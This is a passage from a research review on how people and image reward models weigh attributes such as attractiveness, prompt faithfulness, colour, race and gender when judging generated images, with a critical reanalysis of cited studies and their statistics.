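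Each comparison received 26 votes per question. The scores come from a Bradley–Terry model and add up to about 100 in each column:

| Generator | Preference | Coherence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
| Midjourney | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

DALL-E 3 ranked second on preference and last on coherence, and Stable Diffusion ranked the reverse. The differences are small, so this is only weak evidence that people accept some incoherence in exchange for a style they like. In this version of the model, one generator's chance of beating another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Between these two generators, DALL-E 3 would therefore win 52.4% of votes on preference, and Stable Diffusion would win 51.2% on coherence.

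An error in the data could produce a difference of that size. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen report that Stable Diffusion's images for 19 prompts were corrupted, leaving them bland or senseless, and consider the effect negligible. But those prompts make up 6.7% of the prompts on which Stable Diffusion competed. If the corrupted images won 10% of their votes instead of 50%, Stable Diffusion's overall vote share would fall by 2.7 percentage points, which is more than its deficit against DALL-E 3 on preference.

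The votes also can't show how much people weigh faithfulness to the prompt, because Rapidata hid the prompt when asking about preference. A voter who didn't know that the prompt was "a yellow colored giraffe" had no reason to penalise a brown one. Hiding the prompt makes the preference question a purer measure of visual appeal, but quite different from the one in Pick-a-Pic, where the person choosing wrote the prompt.

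In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) also asked about attributes in separate tasks, using 194 pairs of images. Three people judged each pair in each of nine tasks, one for overall preference and eight for attributes such as distortion, brightness and photorealism. They could always answer "unsure".

About half of the votes on overall preference (49.5%) were "unsure". People were unsure less often about which image was more distorted (31.3%) or more photorealistic (37.5%), and more often about which was more visually compelling (63.6%). So people could often tell which image was more distorted without being sure which they preferred. A forced choice between the two images would not have recorded this indecision.

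The pairs were unusual, however, because Collins and colleagues selected images on which two reward models disagreed substantially. One model learned directly from people's overall ratings (coarse feedback), while the other first predicted separate attributes and then combined them (fine-grained feedback). Voters showed almost no preference, choosing the image the coarse-feedback model scored higher in 25.6% of votes and the one the fine-grained model scored higher in 24.9%. The coarse-feedback model predicted held-out ratings more accurately. This is only weak evidence against collecting attribute judgements, because the attribute labels used in training came from other AI models, not people.

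The fine-grained model's results differ from those of Parthasarathy and colleagues. Its fitted weights were largest for attributes that measure how well the image matches the prompt. The overall ratings here came from people who said how satisfied they were with an image for its prompt and for a particular use, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. That question draws attention to the prompt, which may explain the difference. The automatic measures of the attributes could also have captured how well an image matches its prompt better than they captured its beauty.

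Collins and colleagues then ran a simulation in which they labelled images good or bad by a fixed rule, so they knew which attributes determined the labels. The rule was based on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. When the model could use those three attributes, it gave them appropriate weights. When it could use only other attributes, its accuracy dropped sharply and it put weight on related ones, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling". A questionnaire that omits what annotators care about would have the same problem, and its results could still look reasonable.

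### Separate raters in a study of faces

*AlignFace* (Huang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) has the cleanest design of this kind, though it measures similarity rather than preference. In the study, 78 people looked at a face and two edited versions and chose the version more similar to the original. A separate group of 611 people made the same choice while considering a single attribute, such as lip colour or jaw width. The edits changed between 3 and 15 of 20 attributes by random amounts, which should reduce the correlations between attributes that make their weights hard to separate in ordinary images.

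Huang and colleagues first modelled the overall choices using the measured changes in the images. Instead of multiplying each difference d by a weight w, they fitted a separate curve f(d) for each attribute and added up the curves. Some attributes, such as the face's aspect ratio and forehead height, influenced the choices far more than lip colour or mouth size. The curves were clearly nonlinear, so the same change in an attribute could matter more in one part of its range than in another.

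They next trained a network on the attribute choices, held it fixed, and fitted its attribute predictions to the overall choices. Curves again predicted the overall choices better than a plain weighted sum. If image preferences behave similarly, a single captured weight for anatomy would average over trivial and severe faults, so its value would depend on how many of each the dataset contains.

The study dropped triplets on which between 30% and 70% of people chose the same version, so it probably lost informative close decisions, as HPSv3's agreement threshold does. Even if the design measured similarity perfectly, it might not capture preference, because a person can notice a change in someone's forehead without liking the picture any less.

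### Marked regions

The RichHF dataset, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, records the locations of faults alongside the attribute judgements. Annotators mark the regions of an image that look implausible or don't match the prompt, and the words in the prompt that the image doesn't depict correctly. An analyst can then tell a fault in a hand from one in the background, whereas a single rating for anatomy would combine them.

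Marks of this kind could help estimate how many people notice the malformed hand in the earlier example, which few people look at. People searching for faults usually find more than people choosing a favourite, so the share of markers who find the hand is a rough upper limit on the share of choosers who notice it. If half the markers found it, the hand would have to count against an image by at least 1.22 logits among people who notice it. Using the marks this way would require people other than the markers to choose between paired images that differ in little besides the marked fault.

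### Raters with different personal weights

Annotators can also agree on how much an attribute matters but disagree about which image is better on it. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reanalysed public ratings of faces, photographs, artworks and other things to find out how people's weights differ. Its models represent each picture as a set of numerical features and predict each person's ratings from weights on those features. One version gives everyone the same weights. A second lets people differ in how strongly they weigh a feature, but not in which end of it they prefer. A third lets people prefer opposite ends.

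For artworks, with 553 raters, predictions that used the same attribute weights for everyone correlated with people's ratings at 0.43. Letting the strength of the weights vary by person raised this to 0.55, and letting their direction vary too raised it to 0.58. People differed most in their taste for abstract or figurative art, and 28% of them leaned the opposite way from the group average. Tastes were spread continuously around a mild average preference, so these people did not form a separate group. The pattern was weaker for photographs, and for faces people differed mainly in how strongly they weighted each attribute.

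These proportions depend heavily on who rates the images. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, personal emphasis improved the correlation by only 0.03, against 0.12 in the first group. Higashi could not determine whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference. In the first group, the fitted tastes didn't indicate a person's age, sex or interest in art, so dataset builders can't expect recruiting a mix of ages and sexes to balance annotators' tastes.

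Higashi describes the study as a reanalysis without a preregistered plan, and its participants rated single works, mostly by human artists. Still, it shows how two annotators could both truthfully say that aesthetics matters most to them and choose opposite images. In pooled labels, their choices would partly cancel, and the fitted weight on abstraction would be close to zero even though both care about it.

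### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies asked people how much each attribute matters when they choose between images and then compared the answers with weights fitted to the same people's choices. This is the main gap in the direct evidence. Morris and colleagues made that comparison for homes and films, and Chen and colleagues made a similar one for text. For generated images, Collins and colleagues say they don't know which attributes people consider when they state a preference, and call for research on it.

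The MHP dataset contains much of what such a study would need. Its 170 annotators scored about 16,000 pairs each on average, far more than anyone judged in the studies of homes and films. If the records identify who scored each pair, an analyst could fit each annotator's weights to their overall choices, using attribute ratings from the other two annotators who scored the same pair to limit the halo effect. The researchers would then have to ask the 170 annotators a short set of trade-off questions.

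## Controlled experiments on instructions and image content

Even if the MHP annotators answered trade-off questions, their answers would not show whether they already had those priorities or took them from the instructions. An experimenter can find out by giving different instructions to people who see the same images. Varying each attribute of an image at random would also help, because no two attributes would then consistently go together. Mannering and colleagues tried the first approach with face images. The closest example of the second uses newspaper infographics.

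### Ranking faces by fidelity or aesthetic preference

Mannering and colleagues tested five reward models trained on human preferences. ImageReward favoured attractive faces least, and the researchers suspected that the labelling instructions for its training data, ImageRewardDB, were the reason. To test this, they recruited 51 people online and analysed the answers of 47. Some participants ranked pictures "in terms of image fidelity/quality" and the others ranked them by aesthetic preference. Each person ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets and rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

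Two of the four faces in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a public collection of celebrity portraits, though participants believed that a generator had made all the faces. The main analysis uses only these photographs, which the researchers assume are about equal in fidelity. For each set, they took the participant's attractiveness rating of the photograph she ranked higher and subtracted her rating of the other one. They averaged these differences over her 20 sets and tested whether participants' averages tended to be above zero.

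Participants gave higher ranks to faces they found more attractive under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.0006). The difference in attractiveness between higher-ranked and lower-ranked faces was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). Participants also gave higher ranks to faces that seemed trustworthy, though the evidence was weaker. They did not rank familiar faces higher. Neither the trustworthiness result nor the familiarity result differed significantly between the two instructions.

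Ranking attractive faces higher is a reasonable way to follow the aesthetic instruction, so that result is hardly a bias. The fidelity result is more important, because a sharp photograph can show an unattractive face. But Mannering and colleagues report no effect sizes for these tests, so it is unclear how many points more attractive the favoured faces were than the others.

### Other explanations for the rankings

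Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings may have influenced the ratings. Someone might rank a photograph first because it is sharper, remember liking it, and then rate the face as more attractive. The lack of any link with familiarity suggests that participants didn't simply rate their favourites highly on everything. However, liking a picture is more likely to affect attractiveness ratings than familiarity ratings.

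This could also explain part of the instruction effect, since people who have just ranked faces by aesthetic preference may try to make their attractiveness ratings match their rankings. About nine people saw each set of images, so the researchers could test this by replacing each participant's ratings with the average of the other participants' ratings. Without this test, the study shows that rankings and attractiveness ratings are correlated, but not how much of the correlation comes from attractiveness influencing the rankings.

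The photographs may also differ in quality. Good lighting makes a face more attractive and a picture better, so a participant who judged only quality could still put the more attractive face first. Mannering and colleagues checked that CelebA-HQ's labels marked none of the photographs as blurry. They also ran a program that detects generated images. In 87 of the 100 sets, it rated the generated faces, on average, as more likely to be fake than the photographs. This compares photographs with generated faces, so it doesn't show that any two photographs are equally good. Unequal quality could therefore explain the link with attractiveness under the fidelity instruction, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between instructions, because both groups ranked images from the same sets.

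If the photographs really are equal in fidelity, participants had another reason to use attractiveness, because they had to rank the faces even when they saw no difference in quality. Suppose a participant sees no difference in half of the pairs and ranks the more attractive face higher in those. If quality and attractiveness are unrelated in the other half, she ranks the more attractive face higher in 75% of all pairs, even though she followed the instruction whenever she could. The comparison between photographs therefore can't show that people prefer an attractive face to a visibly better image. Testing that would require pairs in which the less attractive face is clearly the better picture.

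Ranking four faces also differs from a two-alternative forced choice task because the two generated faces may have influenced how participants ordered the photographs. This matters little for HPD v2 and ImageRewardDB, which also derive pairs from rankings, but the result may not apply to Pick-a-Pic, where users see two images and can declare a tie.

The study's 47 participants provide fairly strong evidence that attractive faces ranked higher, but weaker evidence that instructions matter. Mannering and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056. If the two groups were about the same size, the reported p-value implies a 66% chance that a random person from the aesthetic group favoured attractive faces more than a random person from the fidelity group did. The 95% confidence interval is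 roughly 50% to 83%, so the effect could be negligible or large.

Instructions may not be the only reason ImageRewardDB's labels differ. Mannering and colleagues point out that its annotators rate images before ranking them, which could make them think about quality and spend longer on each image. In their own study, people who took longer tended to favour attractive faces less, but the trend was not statistically significant.

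### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues also used the rankings to test whether attractiveness could distort a public leaderboard. They matched the less attractive photograph from each set against the more attractive generated face, and the one the participant had ranked higher won. All photographs shared one Elo rating, and all generated faces shared another. Both ratings started at 1500, and a match could change each by up to 64 points. The final ratings depend on the order of the matches, so they averaged them over 10,000 random orders. They then repeated the simulation with the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face from each set.

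| Instruction | Generated faces more attractive, by 33.8 points | Photographs more attractive, by 9.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Generated faces lead by 117 Elo points | Generated faces lead by 3 |
| Aesthetic | Generated faces lead by 131 | Photographs lead by 24 |
| Both groups together | Generated faces lead by 124 | Photographs lead by 12 |

A lead of 124 Elo points corresponds to winning about two matches in three, and a lead of 12 to winning about 51 or 52 in a hundred. This difference may partly reflect the attractiveness gap, which is more than three times as large in the first simulation. The generated faces averaged 60.8 points for attractiveness and the photographs 48.8, so choosing the best photograph and the worst generated face produced only a small gap in the photograph's favor.

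A straight line through the two combined results gives about 3.1 Elo points per point of attractiveness and puts generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead when attractiveness is equal. Any two results fit a line exactly, so these estimates are only a rough guide. Mannering and colleagues also ran the simulation at a range of attractiveness gaps and found a similar, somewhat irregular upward trend.

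Even under the fidelity instruction, generated faces did about as well as slightly more attractive photographs. Participants may not have seen a difference in fidelity. If so, the simulation shows that attractiveness determines preferences between images that look similar in quality, not that it outweighs visible flaws.

The published error of ±0.6 points covers only the random order of the matches. If each of the 940 rankings supplied one match, sampling error alone would give the lead a standard error of about 11 points, and more because each person ranked 20 sets. Chance could therefore easily explain the photographs' 12-point lead, but not the generated faces' 124-point lead. However, the researchers chose the faces using attractiveness ratings that the rankings may have influenced, which could exaggerate both leads.

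Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness, not as a measurement of how distorted real leaderboards are. A real leaderboard also includes many prompts without faces. If a generator won 66% of the votes on a tenth of the prompts because of its attractive faces, and tied on the rest, its overall lead would be only about 11 Elo points. That could still change the order of two closely matched generators, and a company could gain such a lead by tuning its generator to produce more attractive faces.

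### Infographics with independently varied attributes

*What Catches the Eye?* (Das, Pelia and colleagues, 2026) studied infographics in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose attributes the researcher varies independently. The 65 participants saw mock newspaper pages about a county with 50% unemployment. In each of about 12 trials, they compared two pages side by side, picked the one they preferred and wrote a short reason.

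The infographic on each page varied in three ways. It showed the county's rate alone, with the US average, or with markers at 50% and 100% on a scale. The graphic was a single human figure, a row of figures or a bar chart, and its colour was red or blue. This gives 18 possible versions. The software chose each attribute at random for each page.

Das and colleagues define the effect of a feature as how often people chose pages with that feature, minus the overall average. An attribute's range is the difference between its largest and smallest effects, and its importance is that range divided by the sum of all three ranges.

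| Attribute | Published effects | Range | Published importance | Importance from the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | None −41.6, US average +7.0, scale +34.6 | 76.2 | 58.5% | 76.3% |
| Graphic | Single figure −14.4, bar chart +6.1, row of figures +8.3 | 22.7 | 29.2% | 22.7% |
| Colour | One colour +0.5, the other −0.5 | 1.0 | 12.3% | 1.0% |

The published importance figures don't follow from the published effects, possibly because the software calculated importance for each participant and then averaged the results. If some people preferred red and others blue, their preferences would cancel in the overall effect but not in the individual ranges, so colour's importance would be above 1%. Random variation in each person's few choices would also increase it.

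The effects can't be simple differences in how often people chose a page either. With random pairing, about a third of the pages without a comparison appear beside another such page, and exactly one page in each of those pairs wins. Even if these pages lost all their other trials, people would choose them about 16.7% of the time, or 33.3 points below the 50% average, but the published effect is 41.6 points below. The three ranges add up to 99.9, so the software may have rescaled the effects to a total of 100. Comparison ranks first in both sets of importance figures, but the 58.5% is not a reliable measure of how strongly it influenced people's choices.

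Importance calculated from ranges also depends on which versions the researcher includes. If the study had left out the infographics without a comparison and the other effects had stayed the same, the range for comparison would have been 27.6, and its share by the stated formula would have been 54% instead of 76%. Similarly, adding a few pictures with grotesque anatomy to a study of generated images could raise the calculated importance of anatomy without changing anyone's priorities.

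Das and colleagues also note that the US average and the scale provide different kinds of information, so the result is best read as a preference for some context over none. In addition, an early version of the page said unemployment was well above the national average, which might have made readers want to see that average. The researchers can't confirm which version participants saw.

They have not analysed the roughly 780 written reasons either. Counting how often each person mentioned comparison, graphic type and colour would show roughly whether people's reasons match their choices, but about 12 choices per person is too few to estimate individual weights well.

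### When the most visible difference decides the choice

Das and colleagues warn that choosing between two pages side by side may exaggerate the importance of the most noticeable difference. In their infographics, the comparison stood out most because it added labels or markers. They cite *Subjective visualization experiences* (Koesten, Dimmery and colleagues, 2023), which studied simple bar charts that varied in orientation (vertical or horizontal), colour (blue or grey) and whether a note gave the data source. Of the students recruited from a human–computer interaction course, 86 rated charts one at a time and another 127 chose between pairs.

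In the ratings, a source note raised trust by more than half a point on a five-point scale, and vertical bars raised it by about a fifth of a point. When people chose between two charts, orientation and colour strongly affected which one they trusted more. The source note had a much smaller effect, which Koesten and colleagues could detect only when the charts were otherwise identical. The two tasks used different groups and different scales, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable, but the attributes ranked differently in the two tasks.

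The choices also differed from what people said beforehand. Koesten and colleagues had asked 11 students who had designed charts what affects trust and readability. The students mentioned the source most often as a reason to trust a chart, while orientation did not seem to matter to them. Other people made the later choices, so the mismatch doesn't show that anyone misreported what they weigh.

Interviews with another 20 students suggest one reason for this. Some didn't notice whether a chart had a source note, but those who noticed it said it was a reason to trust the chart. The note is like the malformed hand that the annotator minds but seldom notices. But an attribute can be easy to see and still have little influence. Red and blue are easy to tell apart, yet colour made almost no difference to the average preference for infographics.

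In *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, Fu and Li (2024) model an attribute's usual weight separately from how much it stands out. The usual weights add up to 1. An attribute stands out when an option's value on it is far from the average of the options. In the version with two attributes, the model multiplies the weight of the one that stands out less by δ, a number between 0 and 1, then rescales both weights so that they again add up to 1.

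Suppose an annotator usually gives faithfulness a weight of 0.6 and beauty 0.4, and δ is 0.5. If beauty stands out, its weight becomes

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

and faithfulness falls to 0.43. If faithfulness stands out instead, its weight rises to 0.75. Her priorities are the same in both cases, but her choices would suggest opposite answers about which attribute matters more. An obvious difference in lighting could have this effect when the only error in faithfulness is a small detail in the background.

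The number of attributes also matters in their model. If the attributes shown in an experiment carry only half of the total weight in real decisions, each counts twice as much in the experiment. Fu and Li tested this idea with choices between political candidates. Across 67 published experiments, the effect of a candidate's gender was smaller when the experiment described more attributes. They found the same trend in their own experiment with 1,200 Americans, who saw between two and ten attributes, although the effect with eight was unexpectedly large. A close-up of a face without a prompt gives people little to compare, so attractiveness may have influenced Mannering and colleagues' participants more than it would influence people comparing full scenes.

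### The prominence effect

An attribute's importance can also influence choices more than other kinds of answer. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described this prominence effect in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, republished online in 2012). In a matching task, a person adjusts one attribute until two options seem equally good. When people choose instead, they favour the option that is better on the more important attribute more often than their matching answers would predict.

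*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends this finding to other tasks. People compared options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. They favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when choosing between options or saying how strongly they preferred one, less often when rating them, and least often when matching them or putting a monetary value on them. One explanation is that people asked which option is better tend to decide by the attribute that matters most, while people asked for a quantity have to work out a trade-off.

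Koesten and colleagues connect their results with work on the prominence effect, but "prominent" there means important, not easy to see. If the source note was the most important attribute for judging trust, as the students in the pilot suggested, the prominence effect should have made it influence choices more than ratings. It influenced choices less, so visibility is a better explanation for that result. In the infographic study, comparison may have been both the most important and the most visible attribute, and we cannot tell from the choices how much importance and visibility each contributed.

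The trade-off question about the red bicycle is a matching task, so the prominence effect could make an accurate answer look wrong. Suppose the annotator says the picture with the green door would have to be two units more beautiful to be as good as the plain, faithful one. The researcher shows her exactly that pair several times, and she picks the faithful picture in 70% of trials. If beauty has a weight of 1, her answer implies a weight of 2 for faithfulness, but her choices imply 2.85. She may have answered honestly but decided differently when she had to choose.

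Psychologists disagree about why the task changes people's preferences. Tversky and colleagues proposed that people weigh attributes differently in different tasks. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) ran three experiments in which people rated how attractive gambles were or said how much they would pay for them. The order of preference changed with the question, but not in a way that fitted this theory. Mellers and colleagues found that a different process in each task could explain their results instead. If that also happens with images, no single set of weights would describe both an annotator's choices and her answers to trade-off questions. The researcher could check this by using the weights from each task to predict new choices.

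## Audits of what trained reward models score highly

A reward model is easier to test than an annotator. It gives the same picture and prompt the same score every time, so a researcher can change one attribute, keep the rest as fixed as possible, and record the change in score. For example, a prompt might ask for a red bicycle against a blue door. If making the door green lowers the score by 1 and making the light warmer raises it by 0.5, two lighting improvements of that size would offset the wrong door color.

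Changing one attribute of an image without changing others can be hard. Software that makes a face more attractive, for example, may also make it younger or sharper. The edit itself can also lower the score. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports that in graded edits of a single image, the score fell whichever way the pixels moved from their original values. A researcher who had only darkened the skin in a portrait could have mistaken this penalty for a preference for light skin. By the paper's own test, such edits can isolate skin tone but not body type.

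### Editing faces one attribute at a time

Mannering and colleagues took 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ, the collection of celebrity photographs they also used in their ranking study. They edited the portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and redraws it after someone changes the code. CelebA-HQ has labels for 40 attributes, such as pale skin, narrow eyes and "attractive". For each attribute, the researchers made four versions of every portrait, with random edit strengths between −0.5 and 0.5, which gave 16,000 images. They scored each image with the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with the edit strengths.

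| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" edits | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |
| LAION-Aesthetics (control) | Between −0.31 and 0.31 | Blond hair, 0.37 |
| CLIP (control) | Between −0.27 and 0.27 | Heavy makeup, −0.33 |

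The controls have ranges because the published results list only the five strongest attributes for each scorer. "Attractive" is not among them for either control, so its correlation can be no stronger than the fifth attribute's.

Since the edits went in both directions, an equal penalty for any editing would not produce these correlations, but an unequal penalty could. For example, if the software draws a convincing attractive face but a slightly smeared unattractive one, the smearing may lower the score. The "attractive" edit probably also changes other traits that tend to accompany that label in celebrity photographs, including youth. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that only attractiveness changed.

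The correlations also don't measure how heavily each model weighs attractiveness, because they depend on how much the scores vary for other reasons. A correlation of 0.68 means that the attractiveness edits spread HPSv2.1's scores about 0.93 times as widely as everything else did. For ImageReward, that ratio is 0.31. ImageReward may respond less to attractiveness than HPSv2.1 does, or it may respond three times as strongly to other differences between the 100 faces. The change in score per unit of edit would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

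Mannering and colleagues give an example that comes closer to setting attractiveness against fidelity. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, for an attractive face, then blurred the result and had GPT-Image-2, from 2026, restore it as an unattractive one. The Stable Diffusion picture has misshapen irises, odd teeth and over-smoothed skin, but ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored it higher than the restored picture. PickScore's gap was 0.49, which under the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 62% of people would choose the Stable Diffusion picture. This is a single chosen pair, and nobody asked people which picture they preferred.

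### What the controls and real photographs rule out

PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all started from CLIP. CLIP's own scores fell when the edits added makeup, lipstick or a necklace, and rose when they made the face more masculine. The three models therefore seem to have acquired their strong bias toward attractive faces while training on preference data. That conclusion holds only if the CLIP model used as a control is the version they started from, and the paper doesn't specify whether it is. The comparison with CLIP is also weak evidence about HPSv3 and ImageReward, which started from Qwen2-VL and BLIP.

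LAION-Aesthetics is a different kind of control. Mannering and colleagues describe it as not trained on human preference data, but *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a predictor of human aesthetic preferences. If so, a model can learn something about human taste without attractiveness becoming the attribute most strongly correlated with its scores. Mannering and colleagues see no clear pattern in its strongest correlations, although those with blond hair, earrings, arched eyebrows and no moustache all suggest a preference for feminine faces. Its correlation with attractiveness could be as high as 0.31, so the audit does not show that ImageReward favours attractive faces more than this control does.

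The caption might also affect the results, because "A photo of a face" fits every image in the audit equally well, so prompt faithfulness has almost no influence and other attributes decide the score. Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, with captions that named the edited attribute, and with captions that a language model wrote for each image. The detailed captions tended to weaken the link between attractiveness and score. They removed it for ImageReward, but it persisted for the other four models with every type of caption. Attractiveness may therefore matter less for a detailed prompt than the table suggests.

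Mannering and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, which rules out editing damage as an explanation. They chose HPSv3 because the other models had learned almost entirely from generated images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both the beauty ratings in SCUT-FBP5500, a set of face photographs, and the yes-or-no "attractive" label in CelebA-HQ. Differences in lighting could still explain these results, as in the ranking study, and a correlation of 0.35 leaves 88% of the variation in scores unexplained.

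The researchers then ran a lasso regression, which predicts HPSv3's score from all 40 labels and drops the weaker predictors as a penalty grows. "Attractive" stayed in the model up to a penalty of 0.63, while the next attributes, wearing a hat and having an oval face, dropped out at 0.25. The last label left is always the one with the strongest simple correlation with the score, so the fact that "attractive" came first adds no new evidence. The gap between 0.63 and 0.25 is more informative, because it means that no other label predicts much of what attractiveness leaves unexplained.

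### Did the models inherit this from annotators?

Mannering and colleagues argue that the reward models learned the bias from people who judge faces the way the participants in their ranking study did. They also point out that ImageReward, whose instructions stress fidelity, shows the weakest correlation.

This comparison has only five models, and ImageReward would come last one time in five if their order were random. Besides its annotation procedure, ImageReward also differs from the others in its starting model, BLIP, and it was trained on far fewer labels than PickScore or HPSv2. The instructions given to annotators for the most biased model, HPSv2.1, are unknown. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) says that HPSv2.1 was trained on a later, unreleased version of the HPD v2 dataset.

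The models built on CLIP plausibly inherited their preference for attractive faces from annotators, because it appeared during training on human choices. But even if annotators judged only how well a face was drawn, the models could have learned to reward attractiveness if the better-drawn faces also tended to be more attractive. This is more likely if the network detects attractiveness more easily than small faults in the drawing. In the earlier regression, aesthetics similarly picked up some of the weight that belonged to faithfulness.

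### Race and gender in matched images

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used sets of images that show nearly the same scene with people of different races and genders. One of their three datasets contains only faces, and the other two show people at work and in other settings. They paired the images with prompts such as "a photo of a friendly person", "a photo of a dishonest person" and "a photo of a doctor". For each prompt, they fitted

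score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

after rescaling each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If race and gender made no difference, every coefficient after β₀ would be close to zero. They also ranked the images within each matched set and averaged the ranks for each racial group.

HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest for both positive and negative prompts, so a simple association between White faces and good qualities can't explain the ranking. VQAScore scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the text. It ranked images of White people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones.

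Gender affected scores most when the prompt named an occupation. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were occupations. Faces tended to score higher when their gender matched that of most workers in the occupation in the United States. The only exceptions were majority-female occupations, many of which had higher scores for men's faces.

The gender gaps were larger for plain faces than for pictures with uniforms and workplaces. A face alone contains almost no evidence about someone's job, so the scorers seem to judge faithfulness to the prompt by gender stereotypes when the picture has little else to match. The scorers in the study included CLIP and VQAScore, which were trained on text and images rather than preference labels, so pretraining is a likely source of the gaps.

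The ranks don't show how large the differences are, so a group could come first in every set by a tiny margin. Abdel Magid and colleagues also note that matched images often differ in other ways, such as earrings, facial hair or small background details.

Cai and colleagues reached a different result on race. They used FLUX to generate 100 images per prompt of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, such as baking and fishing. They then scored the images with prompts that didn't mention ethnicity and converted the average scores into shares that add up to 100%, so equal scores would give each group 14.3%. HPSv2.0 gave White people 10.1%, the lowest share of any group, and HPSv2.1 gave them 12.4%.

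Both studies tested models from the HPS family, but one found that images of White people scored highest and the other found that they scored below average. The studies used different prompts and images, so a demographic bias measured on one set of images may not hold on another. The conflicting results also make it harder to attribute the ranking of White people to a fixed preference learned from the annotators.

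### Brightness and colour

Shen and colleagues studied inpainting, in which a generator fills a missing part of a picture. They had several reward models each choose the best and worst of 16 candidates for each picture, then tuned generators on those choices. Generators tuned with HPSv2 produced bright, detailed images with vivid colours, while those tuned with PickScore produced dimmer, simpler images with muted colours.

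Shen and colleagues judged this from example outputs and did not measure brightness or saturation. The pictures also depend on the tuned generator as well as the reward model, so the generator's own tendencies may account for part of the effect. A direct audit would be easy, because software can change brightness by an exact amount without altering the objects in a picture. A researcher could lighten and darken the same pictures in small steps and plot the scores. If the examples are representative, HPSv2's scores should peak when pictures are slightly brighter than the original and PickScore's when they are slightly darker, even if both models penalise large edits.

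HPSv2 and PickScore agreed with people about equally often, despite their apparently opposite colour biases. On 500 pairs of inpainting results, HPSv2 scored the volunteers' favourite higher 82% of the time and PickScore 80%, each with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, also agreed with the volunteers 80% of the time.

### Annotators, images or the pretrained network

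A reward model's weighting could come from the annotators' tastes, the images they compared, or the network it was trained from. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from CLIP, so the starting network alone can't explain why they score colour in opposite ways. Pick-a-Pic's users may like muted pictures more than HPD v2's contractors do. Alternatively, the better generators in HPD v2 may produce more vivid images, so that vividness predicts the winner even if no annotator chose images for it.

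Cai and colleagues made a more controlled comparison for gender. They rescaled each model's scores, then subtracted the average for pictures of women from the average for pictures of men doing the same activity. All the models in this table started from CLIP.

| Scorer | Preference data | Men's average minus women's |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | −0.07 |
| HPSv2.0 | HPD v2 | +0.60 |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased later version | −0.10 |
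| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | −0.12 |
| Experimental model | Image of a man always labelled the winner | +1.53 |
| Experimental model | Image of a woman always labelled the winner | −0.74 |

HPSv2.0's preference for men must have arisen during fine-tuning. In HPD v2 pairs that compared a man with a woman, annotators also favoured men, for 18 of 26 activities. Pick-a-Pic's users favoured women for 11 of 18. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, since coin flips would produce splits at least that uneven about 8% and 48% of the time, respectively. PickScore's small preference for women is also close to CLIP's, so it may come from the backbone instead of the users.

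The last two rows of the table show the effect of the labels alone. Cai and colleagues built 2.94 million pairs that matched in activity and ethnicity but differed in gender, then trained one model with the men marked as winners and another with the women marked as winners. Both training sets also included 537,660 pairs from HPD v2. The images and backbone were the same, so reversing the gender labels caused the difference of 2.27 standard deviations. Real annotators are never this consistent, so the experiment shows that labels can determine how a model weights an attribute, but not how much they usually do. Cai and colleagues also appear to have tested the models on images from the training set, which would exaggerate the effect.

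The effect of the images is harder to isolate. Cai and colleagues report that the labels strongly favor White people, citing figures of 43.3% for HPD v2 and 40.1% for Pick-a-Pic. These appear to be the shares of winning images that show White people. If White people appear in a similar share of the losing images, annotators showed no preference for them. A reward model would still be trained on more White faces than others, and its scores for other faces might be less reliable.

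The best evidence on how backbones affect reward models comes from text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built from different language models had different value biases, even with identical training data and settings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that text reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they started from, even when the analysis separates the reward models by training data.

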